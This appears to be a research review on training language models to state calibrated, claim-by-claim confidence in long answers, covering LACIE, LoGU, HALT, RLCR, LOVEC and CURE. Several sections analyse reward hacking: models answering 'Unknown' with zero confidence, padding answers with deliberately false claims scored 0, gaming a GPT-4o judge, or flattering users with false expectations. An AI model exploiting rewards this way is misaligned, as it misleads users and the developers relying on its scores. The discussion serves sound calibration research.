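Real readers use their own knowledge and forget much of what they read. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) models both in an evaluation of science news. Simulated readers answer questions from background knowledge, read an article, write a short note of what they remember, and answer again using only the note. The researchers adjust the simulation until the distribution of its answers is similar to that of human participants. An article's score is the improvement in accuracy, so it gets no credit for what readers already knew. This score does not measure calibration, but researchers could use the same procedure to compare readers' forecasts before and after reading.

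### Training with a listener

LACIE's simulated listener only accepts or rejects an answer, which is simpler than making a full forecast. For each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions, Mistral 7B wrote ten answers and expressed its confidence in each. Another copy of the model estimated the probability of accepting each answer, and the answer counted as accepted if that probability passed a threshold. The best outcomes were accepting a correct answer and rejecting a wrong one. Rejecting a correct answer was worse, and accepting a wrong one was worst. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used this ranking to make pairs of better and worse answers for DPO, so they did not have to run PPO or train a surrogate.

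With the listener's probability as the confidence score, the AUROC for Mistral 7B rose from 0.54 to 0.74, compared with 0.58 after training on correctness alone. For Llama 3 70B, it rose from 0.53 to 0.80. ECE improved less, from 0.15 to 0.12 for Mistral and from 0.27 to 0.14 for Llama. Both models also declined to answer much more often, although the training data contained no refusals. Mistral's rate rose from 1% to 25%.

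Five people then judged Mistral's answers to 100 questions as if they came from a teammate in a trivia game. The researchers excluded questions the judges knew the answer to. From the published counts, people accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers before training and 17 of 41 afterwards, counting refusals as rejected wrong answers. They accepted 31 of 37 correct answers before and 30 of 37 afterwards. This is more direct evidence of an effect on people than Band and colleagues' test, because the judges had to decide whether to trust an answer without seeing the correct one. But the test was small, and some of the improvement probably comes from refusals.

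These answers convey confidence partly through tone and detail. One answer says the attack on Pearl Harbor was in December and gives the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Such a tone may persuade people to accept a correct answer, but it can't easily show which of 35 claims in a biography is doubtful. LACIE also judges each answer as a whole, so extending it to long texts would raise the same problem of untested claims.

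### Later reader-based methods

Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) build directly on Band and colleagues' work in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They object that the earlier method requires fine-tuning three models, that PPO can be unstable, and that the method doesn't directly apply to answers based on retrieved documents. Such documents can make overconfidence worse. In their test, adding a retrieved document raised both the accuracy and the expected calibration error (ECE) of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to state numerical confidence.

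Jang and colleagues keep the simulated user but no longer train the model that writes the answers. That model writes an answer from each of up to 20 documents, and the simulated user makes ten decisions based on each answer. The share of correct decisions becomes the training target for a separate forecaster, which learns to predict from the request and the document alone whether the user will decide correctly. Before the model writes anything, the forecaster can then choose the document most likely to lead to correct decisions. Jang and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than the methods they compared it with. However, the user gets one score for the whole answer, not the claim-by-claim confidence that Band and colleagues were trying to achieve.

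A reader's predictions can also test whether a text is faithful to the model's belief. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) take a new answer from the model, hide one word and ask a judge model to predict it, once after reading a summary of the model's possible answers and once after reading 50 sampled answers. If the judge's predictions are the same both times, the summary has preserved the information in the samples about the model's uncertainty.

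This test scored a good summary above one that left out some possibilities or details in 94% of cases, compared with 48% when a judge model rated the summaries directly. It scored a summary that expressed uncertainty above one that gave only the most common answer in 95% of cases, compared with just 25% for direct ratings. A reward based on what a reader can predict may therefore be more reliable than asking a model how well a text conveys uncertainty, but it takes 67 minutes on eight high-end GPUs for 1,000 questions. Kirchhof and colleagues found that even reasoning models had difficulty describing their own range of answers, while sampling answers and summarizing them worked well.

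*RLHS* (2025) rewards a chatbot using ratings from simulated users, who ask for advice, buy something and learn whether it meets their needs before rating the conversation. If they rated the advice immediately, the chatbot could earn a high rating by raising false expectations. Band and colleagues' reward also avoids this problem, because it compares the reader's forecast with the correct answer. But it doesn't weight mistakes by the harm they could do, so an error about a drug dose counts the same as one about a film title.

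None of these later studies repeats Band and colleagues' full procedure on a newer model, so the evidence that a log score on readers' forecasts calibrates long texts still comes from one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. The most useful follow-up would be to train a current model with several questions per text, including yes-or-no questions that don't require a list of alternative answers, and have people make decisions without seeing the correct answers.

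## How do fact-checked claims teach a model where to hedge?

A reward based on one question per paragraph leaves most of the paragraph untested. Fact-checking gives a verdict on every claim, so researchers can write training answers that hedge the false claims and state the true ones plainly. Yang and colleagues developed this approach in LoGU, first posted in 2024. They identify two faults in how models hedge. Models rarely express uncertainty ("uncertainty suppression"), and when they do, they often hedge things they know ("uncertainty misalignment"). LoGU addresses each fault with separate training data in a separate training stage.

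### Good and bad rewrites

The training data starts with the model's own answers. For the original Meitner biography, the procedure would go as follows:

1. GPT-4o splits the answer into eight claims and checks them against passages from Wikipedia or Google. It rejects the shared Nobel Prize and the death in Stockholm.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected claims with the help of some standard patterns. "She died in Stockholm" becomes "I am not sure where she died".
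3. GPT-4o joins all the claims into a new text.

The result might read:

> Lise Meitner was a physicist, born in Vienna in 1878. She worked in Berlin with the chemist Otto Hahn and left Germany in 1938. It is unclear whether she shared Hahn's 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. She died in 1968, but I am not sure where.

The last hedge shows which fact is missing but leaves out the model's guess. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would have kept "Stockholm" and added a phrase to show how uncertain that answer was.

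To make a bad example, the same procedure runs in reverse. It hedges true claims and leaves the false ones alone:

> I am not sure what Lise Meitner's profession was, or where and when she was born. It is unclear whether she worked with Otto Hahn or left Germany. She shared the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hahn and died in Stockholm, but I am not sure in which year.

The published training examples contain some mistakes. One "good" answer calls it unclear whether the philosopher Leibniz contributed to physics and diplomacy, although he worked in both. The checker apparently rejected a true claim. Another calls Suthida of Thailand the queen consort, then adds "I do not know what her specific royal title is".

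Some of the hedging patterns, such as "there is no information about", describe what people know rather than what the model knows. After training, one model wrote that the identity of Aegon the Conqueror's parents "remains uncertain". Aegon is a character created by George R. R. Martin, whose books name his parents, so a reader who takes the hedge literally will believe something false.

### A cap on hedges

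Yang and colleagues limit hedges to a share α of the claims in a good rewrite. If an answer has S true claims and F false ones, the number of false claims they hedge is:

min(α ÷ (1 − α) × S, F)

They set α to 0.2, which caps hedges at one for every four true claims. Mistral 7B's original biographies average 17.7 true and 27.9 false claims. Without the cap, a good rewrite would have 28 hedges and 18 plain statements. With the cap, it has about four hedges and leaves out the other 23 or 24 false claims. The model therefore learns to leave out about five false claims for every one it learns to hedge.

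The bad rewrites have a similar cap. An average one would contain 28 false statements, seven hedged true claims and no true claim stated plainly. This makes good and bad rewrites easy to tell apart even without looking at the hedges.

The factual accuracy of Mistral's biographies was lower with a higher cap in the first stage of training, at 47.0% when α was 0.8 compared with 54.5% when α was 0.2. The cap made little difference to accuracy on the other two datasets.

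### Two stages of training

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on the good rewrites, with 37,000 to 39,000 examples for each model. It teaches the model to hedge but never shows it a misplaced hedge. The second stage is DPO, with about 24,000 examples. It ranks the good rewrite above the original answer and the original above the bad rewrite, which gives three pairs per prompt. For each pair, the model minimizes:

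loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(better) ÷ π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) ÷ π₀(worse))])

Here π is the probability that the current model gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability the model gave it after the first stage. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its first-stage version. The loss falls when the model favours the better answer more strongly than it did after the first stage.

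DPO alone gave Llama 3 8B higher factual accuracy on biographies (74.8%) than both stages together (71.4%). But its uncertain accuracy, the share of hedges on facts the model can't give when asked, fell from 70.9% to 62.4%. Yang and colleagues say a model trained this way does not express uncertainty effectively. One likely reason is that DPO compares whole answers, and the better answer usually contains fewer false claims. A model that rarely hedges can therefore reduce the loss by learning which claims to leave out.

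### Results

The table shows the results for biographies. Llama's true claims follow from its factual accuracy and number of false claims.

| Model | Factual accuracy | Uncertain accuracy | False claims per answer | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.9% | – | 20.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, first stage | 58.5% | 69.7% | 11.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, both stages | 71.4% | 70.9% | 4.84 | 12.1 |
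| Mistral 7B | 38.8% | – | 27.9 | 17.7 |
| Mistral 7B, first stage | 54.5% | 77.1% | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| Mistral 7B, both stages | 65.4% | 80.7% | 6.54 | 12.3 |

Both models made about three quarters fewer false claims. Their hedges were also better placed than random ones, which would have an uncertain accuracy of roughly 48% for Llama and 61% for Mistral. But Llama had already reached 69.1% with worked examples in the prompt, so training improved the accuracy of its claims much more than it improved the placement of its hedges.

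Llama's factual accuracy rose from 85.5% to 91.5% on LongFact and from 74.4% to 86.0% on WildHallucinations. About half of its hedges on these datasets were about facts it could give correctly when asked.

The out-of-domain test used ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that were not in the training data. Llama's factual accuracy rose from 77.9% to 87.3%. This is LoGU's most encouraging result, because false claims fell from 3.9 to 2.0 per answer while true claims stayed at about 14. Mistral's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 84.3%, but its true claims fell from about ten to eight.

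Yang and colleagues also trained Llama on data made from Mistral's answers. Llama's factual accuracy on biographies was then 69.2%, compared with 71.4% when the data came from its own answers, and its hedges were slightly less accurate. The researchers conclude that a model should learn from its own answers in the DPO stage. The small gap also suggests that much of what Llama learns applies to both models, for instance that dates are often wrong. Doubts about dates made up 39% of the trained Llama's hedges in biographies.

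### What the measures count

Factual accuracy counts only unhedged claims, so a model can raise its score by hedging more. After training, Mistral's biographies averaged 12.3 true claims, 6.5 false ones and 6.3 hedged ones. The share of all claims that were both unhedged and true rose from 39% to 49%, while factual accuracy rose by more, to 65%.

Leaving claims out also raises the score. Mistral made 21.4 fewer false claims per biography but added only 6.3 hedges, so at least 70% of the reduction came from omitted claims. Later claims in a biography are more often wrong, so stopping earlier would also have improved accuracy. LoGU's experiments don't include a comparison with shortened answers, so they don't show by how much.

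Uncertain accuracy counts a hedge on a wrong answer as correct, even if the model would give that same answer every time. That is reasonable from a reader's point of view, but it measures error rather than the model's doubt. The metric also leaves out false claims that the model should have hedged and didn't.

A model trained with LoGU either hedges a claim or doesn't, which Yang and colleagues consider easier for people to interpret than degrees of doubt. But in the trained Mistral's answers, 65% of unhedged claims are true in biographies and 91% on LongFact. A reader can't tell from the wording which rate applies, but a confidence number for each claim could show the difference.

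Three students rated answers from Mistral for helpfulness and preferred those from the model trained with a 20% cap. However, the answers they saw had true, false and uncertain claims highlighted, and their instructions tied helpfulness to the balance between these three kinds of claim. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how useful the hedges are to someone who doesn't know which claims are false.

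GPT-4o made the training data and checked the results, so a model could improve its results by learning what GPT-4o accepts. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments, and Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce any of the five related methods they tested.

### When the model can't choose its topics

UNCLE's questions list the aspects that an answer must cover, which gives a model less room to improve by changing the subject. Yang and colleagues used them to test three kinds of training with equal amounts of data. One was LoGU's recipe for long answers. Another used short trivia answers, where the model learned to say that it didn't know unless all ten of its sampled answers were right. The third was a mixture with 70% long answers. The table shows how Llama 3 8B handled long questions:

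| Training | Unknown aspects hedged | Known aspects stated correctly | Factual accuracy | All aspects handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 81.6% | 58.0% | 50.7% |
| Short answers | 13.4% | 73.7% | 56.7% | 50.5% |
| Mixture | 34.2% | 65.7% | 58.5% | 53.6% |
| Long answers (LoGU) | 40.7% | 57.6% | 51.5% | 51.1% |

The last column counts both the known aspects a model stated correctly and the unknown ones it hedged. LoGU's recipe made Llama hedge far more of what it didn't know but also state much less of what it did know, so its overall figure hardly changed. Mistral's rose somewhat more, from 46.9% to 52.0%.

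Llama's factual accuracy fell, which seems to contradict LoGU's results. This may be partly because UNCLE's checker counts a missing aspect as incorrect. One can calculate from the published rates that the trained Llama hedged 17% of the aspects it knew. It got wrong or omitted another 25%, and that share was 17% before training. A model that has learned to omit doubtful claims may keep omitting them even when the question asks for them.

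Training on long answers also helped with short ones. Llama hedged 71% of the unknown aspects in short answers, up from 2%, and handled 65% of all aspects correctly, up from 56%. Training on short answers helped much less with long ones, so a developer who wants hedges in biographies probably has to train on long answers.

### Later versions of the recipe

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) also splits a model's own answers into claims and checks each one, but mostly removes errors instead of hedging them. In mathematics and other tasks where each step depends on the last, it replaces the first wrong step and everything after it with "Unsure from here". Developers can make the model more cautious by building the training data from the worst of several sampled answers. The most cautious setting raised Llama 3 70B's share of correct claims or steps from 51% to 87% across biographies,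 mathematics, medicine and coding, but its answers were about half as complete as those from ordinary fine-tuning.

HALT compares its method with a model trained on answers with the last few claims cut off, a comparison that LoGU lacks. HALT balanced correctness and completeness better than this model, so its gain does not come from brevity alone. A variant of HALT marks doubtful claims as "Unsure" instead of removing them. This keeps the answer complete and shows the reader the model's guess, which LoGU's hedges leave out.

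Another option is to label claims by the model's uncertainty instead of fact-checking them. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, estimated uncertainty from the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the words of each claim. They kept the original training answers and appended a "reflection" that listed the most uncertain quarter of the claims. The trained model usually flagged uncertain claims better than chance, but its flags hardly matched its errors. The average of the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged was 50% to 55%, where 50% is chance. Even the best possible threshold on the uncertainty score would have raised this average to only about 62%.

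Fact-checks also can't distinguish what a model knows from what it guessed correctly. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing which claims to delete from training answers. Evidence Rewrite takes the model's own answers and keeps the claims a fact-checker supports. Recall Rewrite takes answers written by people and keeps the claims the model can recall when asked about them in several ways.

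With Qwen 3 4B, the share of supported claims in biographies was 36% after ordinary fine-tuning, 42% with Evidence Rewrite and 56% with Recall Rewrite. The model trained with Recall Rewrite refused to write biographies for about half of the 500 people, almost all of them people about whom the ordinary fine-tuned model had made things up. The biographies it did write had roughly ten supported claims each, about as many as the ordinary model's.

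The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, since the two methods start from different answers. But it suggests a simple change to LoGU, hedging a claim if the checker rejects it or the model can't recall it reliably. Lucky guesses would then get a hedge, and the fact-check would still catch false claims that the model repeats every time.

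## How should a reward score the confidence given to each claim?

LoGU's training answers teach a model which claims to hedge, but not how strongly to hedge them. Researchers can use reinforcement learning to teach it to write "95%" after one claim and "60%" after another. A checker decides whether each claim is true, and the reward is higher when the model's stated confidence matches the checker's verdict. Researchers first developed such rewards for questions with a single answer, where it is easier to see what can go wrong.

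### Rewards for a single answer

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, treat confidence as a bet. The reward is the logarithm of the stated confidence if the answer is right, and the logarithm of 1 minus the confidence if it is wrong. Band and colleagues apply the same log score to readers' forecasts, and again a wrong answer given with full confidence gets the lowest reward. The model states its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers treat the two ends as 0.1% and 99.9% to keep the reward finite.

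PPO trains only the confidence number that follows the model's answer. The answer stays fixed, so the model can't raise its reward by changing it. On trivia questions, training cut Llama 3 8B's ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The gains were smaller on subjects outside the training data, such as medical exam questions, where ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 but AUROC reached only 0.66.

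Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the answer and the confidence together. Their method, RLCR, adds a Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real confidence.

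One test of RLCR used Qwen2.5 7B and questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. A model trained only for correctness got 63.0% right with an ECE of 0.37, while the RLCR model got 62.1% right with an ECE of 0.03. On six other datasets, RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, which is still high but lower than the 0.46 of the model trained only for correctness. RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating their confidence. Without this analysis, ECE on the original questions rose only to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

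If a log score replaced the Brier score in this formula, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. That answer earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out when a reward allows it. A proper scoring rule is safe if a right answer given with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer given with almost no confidence. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with different rewards on a similar set of questions with missing paragraphs:

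| Reward | Right answer, confidence near 0 | Wrong answer, confidence near 0 | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 0 | 0 | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier with double weight | −1 | 0 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log | very negative | 0 | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier or log alone | −1 or very negative | 0 | about 0% | about 0% |

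The unsafe rewards did the most relative damage on hard questions. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The damage also depended on the data. On one set of maths problems, the reward that combined correctness with a log score lowered accuracy on easy problems only from 95% to 94%, so a developer could miss the problem for a while.

Safe rewards can still make a model lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues designed some that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others that do the opposite. Models were generally less overconfident when the reward penalized overconfidence more heavily, and training for correctness alone produced the most overconfident models. On the easiest group in a set of harder maths problems, however, the reward that penalized overconfidence most led to 33% accuracy, compared with 53% for correctness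 alone. The theory doesn't explain this drop, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

### What changes with many claims

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tried questions with several right answers, where the model lists the answers it knows with a confidence for each. Training reduced ECE from 0.532 to 0.082 and raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.69. This setup is close to scoring claims one by one, but the responses are only lists of names or dates, and the answers again stay fixed during confidence training.

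GRPO usually gives each complete answer one reward. Suppose a model writes two answers about Lise Meitner, and the reward is the average of 1 − (confidence − truth)² over the claims:

| | She was a physicist (true) | She was born in Vienna (true) | She shared Hahn's Nobel Prize (false) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 99%, earns 1.00 | 95%, earns 1.00 | 90%, earns 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Answer B | 60%, earns 0.84 | 60%, earns 0.84 | Not mentioned | 0.84 |

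Answer B has the higher reward, so GRPO makes everything in it more likely, including the needlessly low 60% scores. It makes everything in Answer A less likely, including the well-judged 99%. With enough answers, such mistakes should partly cancel out, but the model learns slowly because all the claims in an answer share one reward, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

Adding up the claims' scores gives a model an incentive to include any claim that scores above zero, whereas averaging them gives it an incentive to leave out doubtful claims.

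*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives each fact its own credit. It trains for factual accuracy, not stated confidence, but both require assigning credit to individual claims. GPT-4o splits the model's reasoning into facts and identifies the words that express each one. A checker scores each fact against the evidence, and training adjusts the reward signal for those words alone. To test whether a verdict seems reliable, the researchers remove the most relevant sentence of evidence. If the verdict hardly changes, it probably didn't rest on that evidence, so training makes a weaker adjustment.

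When Xie and colleagues spread the credit for each fact over its whole sentence, Qwen2.5 3B's average score on four tests of factual errors fell from 25.4 to 24.4. Treating all verdicts as equally reliable lowered the score by about as much. The drops are modest, but they suggest that noisy labels matter as well as misplaced credit.

Credit should be easier to assign for stated confidence, because the number comes right after its claim. GRPO still has to compare each score's reward with others, and a claim may appear in only one of the sampled answers. One solution would be to fix the text and sample several scores for the same claim. Any difference in reward would then come only from the scores.

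A reward can also combine the claims' confidences into one for the whole answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for maths solutions by multiplying the confidences or taking the lowest. Taking the lowest worked better for single claims, while multiplying gave better calibration for whole solutions. Combining confidences makes sense in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a solution. It suits long biographies less well, since nearly all of them would get a low combined confidence.

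### LOVEC: a score after each sentence

Zhang and colleagues developed LOVEC for long factual answers, and Zhang and colleagues presented it at the ACL conference in July 2026. The model writes a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and a checker rates how true the sentence is on the same scale. Dividing both by 10 gives a confidence c and a rating f. The GRPO reward is then, up to a scaling factor:

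reward = average over sentences of 1 + [f × ln c + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c)] ÷ R

R is a constant that keeps the numbers in a convenient range. If f is 1 or 0, the part in square brackets is the ordinary log score. A mixed sentence can get a rating between 0 and 1, and the confidence that scores best is then equal to that rating.

The published code makes two further changes. It raises the size of each sentence's reward to the power of 1.5, which spreads good and bad scores further apart, and it adds a small bonus for true sentences. One can calculate the resulting rewards from the code:

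| Sentence | Score of 0 | Score of 5 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely true | −30.1 | 28.5 | 33.1 |
| Half true | 0.8 | 27.7 | 0.8 |
| Completely false | 31.6 | 27.0 | −31.6 |

A false sentence with a score of 0 gets almost as much reward as a true one with a score of 10, and more than a half-true sentence with a perfect score. This reward is unsafe by Tan and colleagues' test, because a model could write obvious falsehoods and give them all 0. The trained model did not do this. On WildHallucinations, the set of topics from real chatbot conversations, the average truth rating went from 0.72 to 0.73 and the average length from 134 to 131 words. Training made only one pass through the data, changed fewer than 1% of the model's parameters and penalized drift from the original model, which may have kept the model from learning to exploit the reward.

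The power of 1.5 also means that the reward is no longer exactly a proper scoring rule. For a sentence with a 70% chance of being true, the expected reward is highest at a confidence of about 72%, but this difference hardly matters on a scale with eleven steps.

LOVEC also has a DPO version. The original model writes an answer, and the checker rates each sentence. The better answer in each pair uses these ratings as the confidence scores. The worse answer has the same sentences, each with a random different score:

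> Better: Lise Meitner was a physicist, born in Vienna in 1878. (10) She shared the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hahn. (1)
>
> Worse: Lise Meitner was a physicist, born in Vienna in 1878. (4) She shared the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hahn. (8)

The two answers have identical text, so the model can tell them apart only by their scores, which avoids the problem in the example with Answers A and B. But if the checker gave only 0 or 10, the better answer would never contain a middle score, even for the kind of claim that is true 70% of the time. The graded ratings reduce this problem but don't remove it. A random wrong score can also be very close to the right one, and training on that pair then favors 9 over 8 as strongly as it would favor 9 over 0.

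### LOVEC's results

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on WildHallucinations with iterative tagging, in which the models score sentences they can't change. GPT-4o's ratings serve as the ground truth. LUQ, the main comparison, estimates confidence by comparing an answer with others sampled from the same model.

| Method | Brier score | ECE for graded ratings | Rank correlation (100 is perfect) |
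|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.145 | 0.215 | 56.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.091 | 0.152 | 51.1 |
| GRPO, log reward | 0.057 | 0.025 | 57.0 |
| GRPO, quadratic reward | 0.070 | 0.087 | 55.1 |
| GRPO, linear reward | 0.085 | 0.108 | 54.3 |
| DPO, GPT-4o as checker | 0.060 | 0.050 | 60.4 |
| DPO, Llama 3 8B as checker | 0.072 | 0.098 | 58.0 |

The trained models have much better Brier scores than LUQ, but GRPO ranks the sentences no better and DPO only slightly better. The results are similar for biographies and PopQA, where the correlations are less than two points above LUQ's. Training therefore mostly improved the level of confidence. LUQ's scores were not corrected against checked facts, and a simple correction curve might have removed much of the difference in Brier score.

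LOVEC's clearer advantage over LUQ is speed. It was twenty times as fast in a test with Gemma 2 9B on 792 prompts. The two methods' scores also seem to contain different information, since averaging LUQ's score with that of the DPO-trained Llama raised the correlation on biographies from 67.4 to 72.5. However, averaging worsened the Brier score and eliminated the speed advantage.

The log reward did better than the linear and quadratic rewards on every measure. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its being a proper scoring rule that punishes confident errors sharply. The quadratic reward is also proper, so only the sharp punishment distinguishes the log reward from it. The linear reward is not proper because it encourages exaggeration. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, a model earns the highest expected linear reward by stating 100% confidence.

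### Who checks the facts during training?

GRPO needs a verdict on every sentence of every new answer during training, and Zhang and colleagues considered GPT-4o too expensive for that. Instead, they had a frozen copy of the model being trained check the sentences against search results or other evidence. DPO needs verdicts only once, before training starts, so the main DPO version could use GPT-4o.

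This makes the main comparison between GRPO and DPO uneven. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings for the final test, so the DPO model may have learned some of GPT-4o's rating tendencies. When Llama was the checker for both, GRPO had the better Brier score (0.057 against 0.072) and DPO had a slightly better correlation (58.0 against 57.0).

Encouragingly, an 8-billion-parameter model can check its own sentences well enough for the results to be used in training. It compares each sentence with a document, which is easier than recalling the fact, but the method depends on having such documents. GPT-4o seems an adequate judge here, since its ratings of 312 sentences correlated at 0.88 with the average of two people's ratings.

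### CURE: reasoning, then a list of claims

*Think Through Uncertainty*, from April 2026, introduces a method called CURE that scores individual claims. The model reasons about the question, giving its confidence in each fact and the reasons for it, then lists the claims with a probability for each. In one worked example, about the Haymarket riot of 1886, the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before gets 0.4, and the vaguer claim that they killed several gets 0.95. A program then removes claims whose probability is below a chosen threshold, and the model writes a normal answer from the rest, with the probabilities alongside. A higher threshold makes the answer more accurate but less complete.

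Training has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from about 3,000 examples. VERISCORE checks the claims in them, and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrites the confidence to be above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. A round of GRPO then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
2. DPO trains the confidence. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and the one with the worst Brier score becomes the worse answer in a pair. Llama 3.3 70B corrects its probabilities and the reasoning behind them, but leaves the claims alone, to make the better answer.
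3. GRPO trains the claims to be true. Each true claim earns 1, and every claim costs 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. This reward applies to the words of the claims and skips the words and numbers that express confidence.

Like LOVEC's DPO pairs, the second stage keeps the claims and changes only the confidence. The third stage doesn't fully protect what the model has learned about confidence, because the same parameters produce both the claims and their probabilities. In practice, the probabilities improved slightly during that stage.

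### Why the joint reward failed

The obvious alternative is to extend RLCR to many claims and train truth and confidence together. *Think Through Uncertainty* tests this with the following reward, where z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and p is the stated probability:

reward = sum over claims of z + [1 − (z − p)²] − cost

The model became more accurate, but about 95% of its probabilities were above 0.9, whether the claims were true or not. The table shows this and other versions for Llama 3.1 8B on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke factual errors. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows the Brier score that a model with the same accuracy would get by giving every claim a probability equal to that accuracy.

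| Training after the first stage | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 | 0.200 | 0.171 |
| Joint GRPO, 16 answers per prompt | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.620 | 0.192 | 0.135 |
| GRPO for confidence only | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.602 | 0.197 | 0.169 |
| DPO for confidence | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.648 | 0.214 | 0.144 |
| DPO, then GRPO for truth (full CURE) | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 | 0.195 | 0.132 |

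CURE ranks claims best, but its AUROC of 0.667 is modest, and in every row, using the same constant probability for every claim would have given a better Brier score. The probabilities can help a reader decide what to check first, but they are too inaccurate to take literally. DPO by itself improved the ranking but worsened the Brier score. This fits the way the pairs work, since they push each probability towards a verdict on that one claim rather than towards the share of similar claims that are true.

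The paper gives two reasons why joint training failed. First, as the model improves, most of its claims are true, so high confidence is usually rewarded. Second, GRPO compares whole answers that contain different claims, so differences in reward depend mainly on which claims are true. During training, the confidence part of the reward rose and fell almost exactly with the truth part.

The incentive for honest confidence was weak, as a calculation not in the paper shows. Suppose 84% of a model's claims are true and it can't tell which. If it gives them all 100% confidence instead of 84%, it loses (1 − 0.84)² = 0.026 points per claim. At high confidence, making one more claim true adds at least a full point. A model with limited training will therefore learn to make more of its claims true before it learns to state its confidence honestly.

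The researchers tried to compensate by giving false claims more weight in the Brier score, but the AUROC only rose from 0.620 to 0.621. If true and false claims carry equal total weight, the score is also no longer proper, because the best single confidence for the model in this example becomes 50% instead of 84%.

The joint reward has another flaw. The calculation below is also not from the paper, and it assumes that the cost per claim was 0.6, as in the main experiments:

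| Claim | Reward |
|---|---|
| True, with a probability of 1 | 1 + 1 − 0.6 = 1.4 |
| False, with a probability of 0 | 0 + 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| False, with a probability of 1 | 0 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 |

A model would gain 0.4 points by adding a claim that it knows to be false and giving it a probability of 0. A claim with a chance p of being true earns 0.4 + p² on average if the model states p honestly, so every additional claim raises the expected reward. The penalty for each claim was meant to discourage padding, but the points for good confidence scoring more than cancel it. For a claim to raise the expected reward only when its chance of being true is above 60%, as in CURE's third stage, the penalty would have to be 1 + 0.6² = 1.36.

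The model doesn't seem to have exploited this by listing falsehoods, since its accuracy rose and its probabilities were nearly all high. But the flaw still makes the comparison between answers noisier, because a longer list can score higher than a better-calibrated one. Adding two false claims with a probability of 0 earns 0.8 points, while lowering the confidence in an existing false claim from 90% to 30% earns only 0.72.

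### Does GRPO work for confidence or not?

Zhang and colleagues recommend GRPO when enough computing power is available, while *Think Through Uncertainty* concludes that it gives too weak a signal, even when confidence is the only target. The two studies differ in almost everything that could matter:

| | LOVEC | CURE |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Sentence | Claim |
| Labels | Ratings from 0 to 10 | True or false for GRPO |
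| Checker for GRPO | A copy of the model, with evidence supplied | VERISCORE, with evidence from a search |
| Where confidence appears | One number after each sentence | In the reasoning and again in a list |
| GRPO reward | Log score, averaged, with a small bonus for truth | Brier score, alone or with a large reward for truth |
| Measure of ranking | Correlation with ratings | AUROC |

The studies disagree partly because they emphasize different things. In CURE's ablation, GRPO for confidence alone reduced ECE from 0.157 to 0.136 and left the ranking unchanged. In LOVEC, GRPO reduced Llama's ECE from 0.152 to 0.025 but improved the correlation by only six points. In both cases, GRPO improved the overall level of confidence more than it improved the separation of true claims from false ones. DPO ranked Llama's fixed sentences slightly better than GRPO on all three of LOVEC's datasets, which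 agrees with CURE. But when the models wrote their own text, GRPO did slightly better.

Neither the scoring rule nor the large reward for truth can be the whole explanation. LOVEC's quadratic reward is close to a Brier score, and with GRPO it still improved on supervised fine-tuning by every measure. CURE's version without the large reward for truth did no better at ranking claims.

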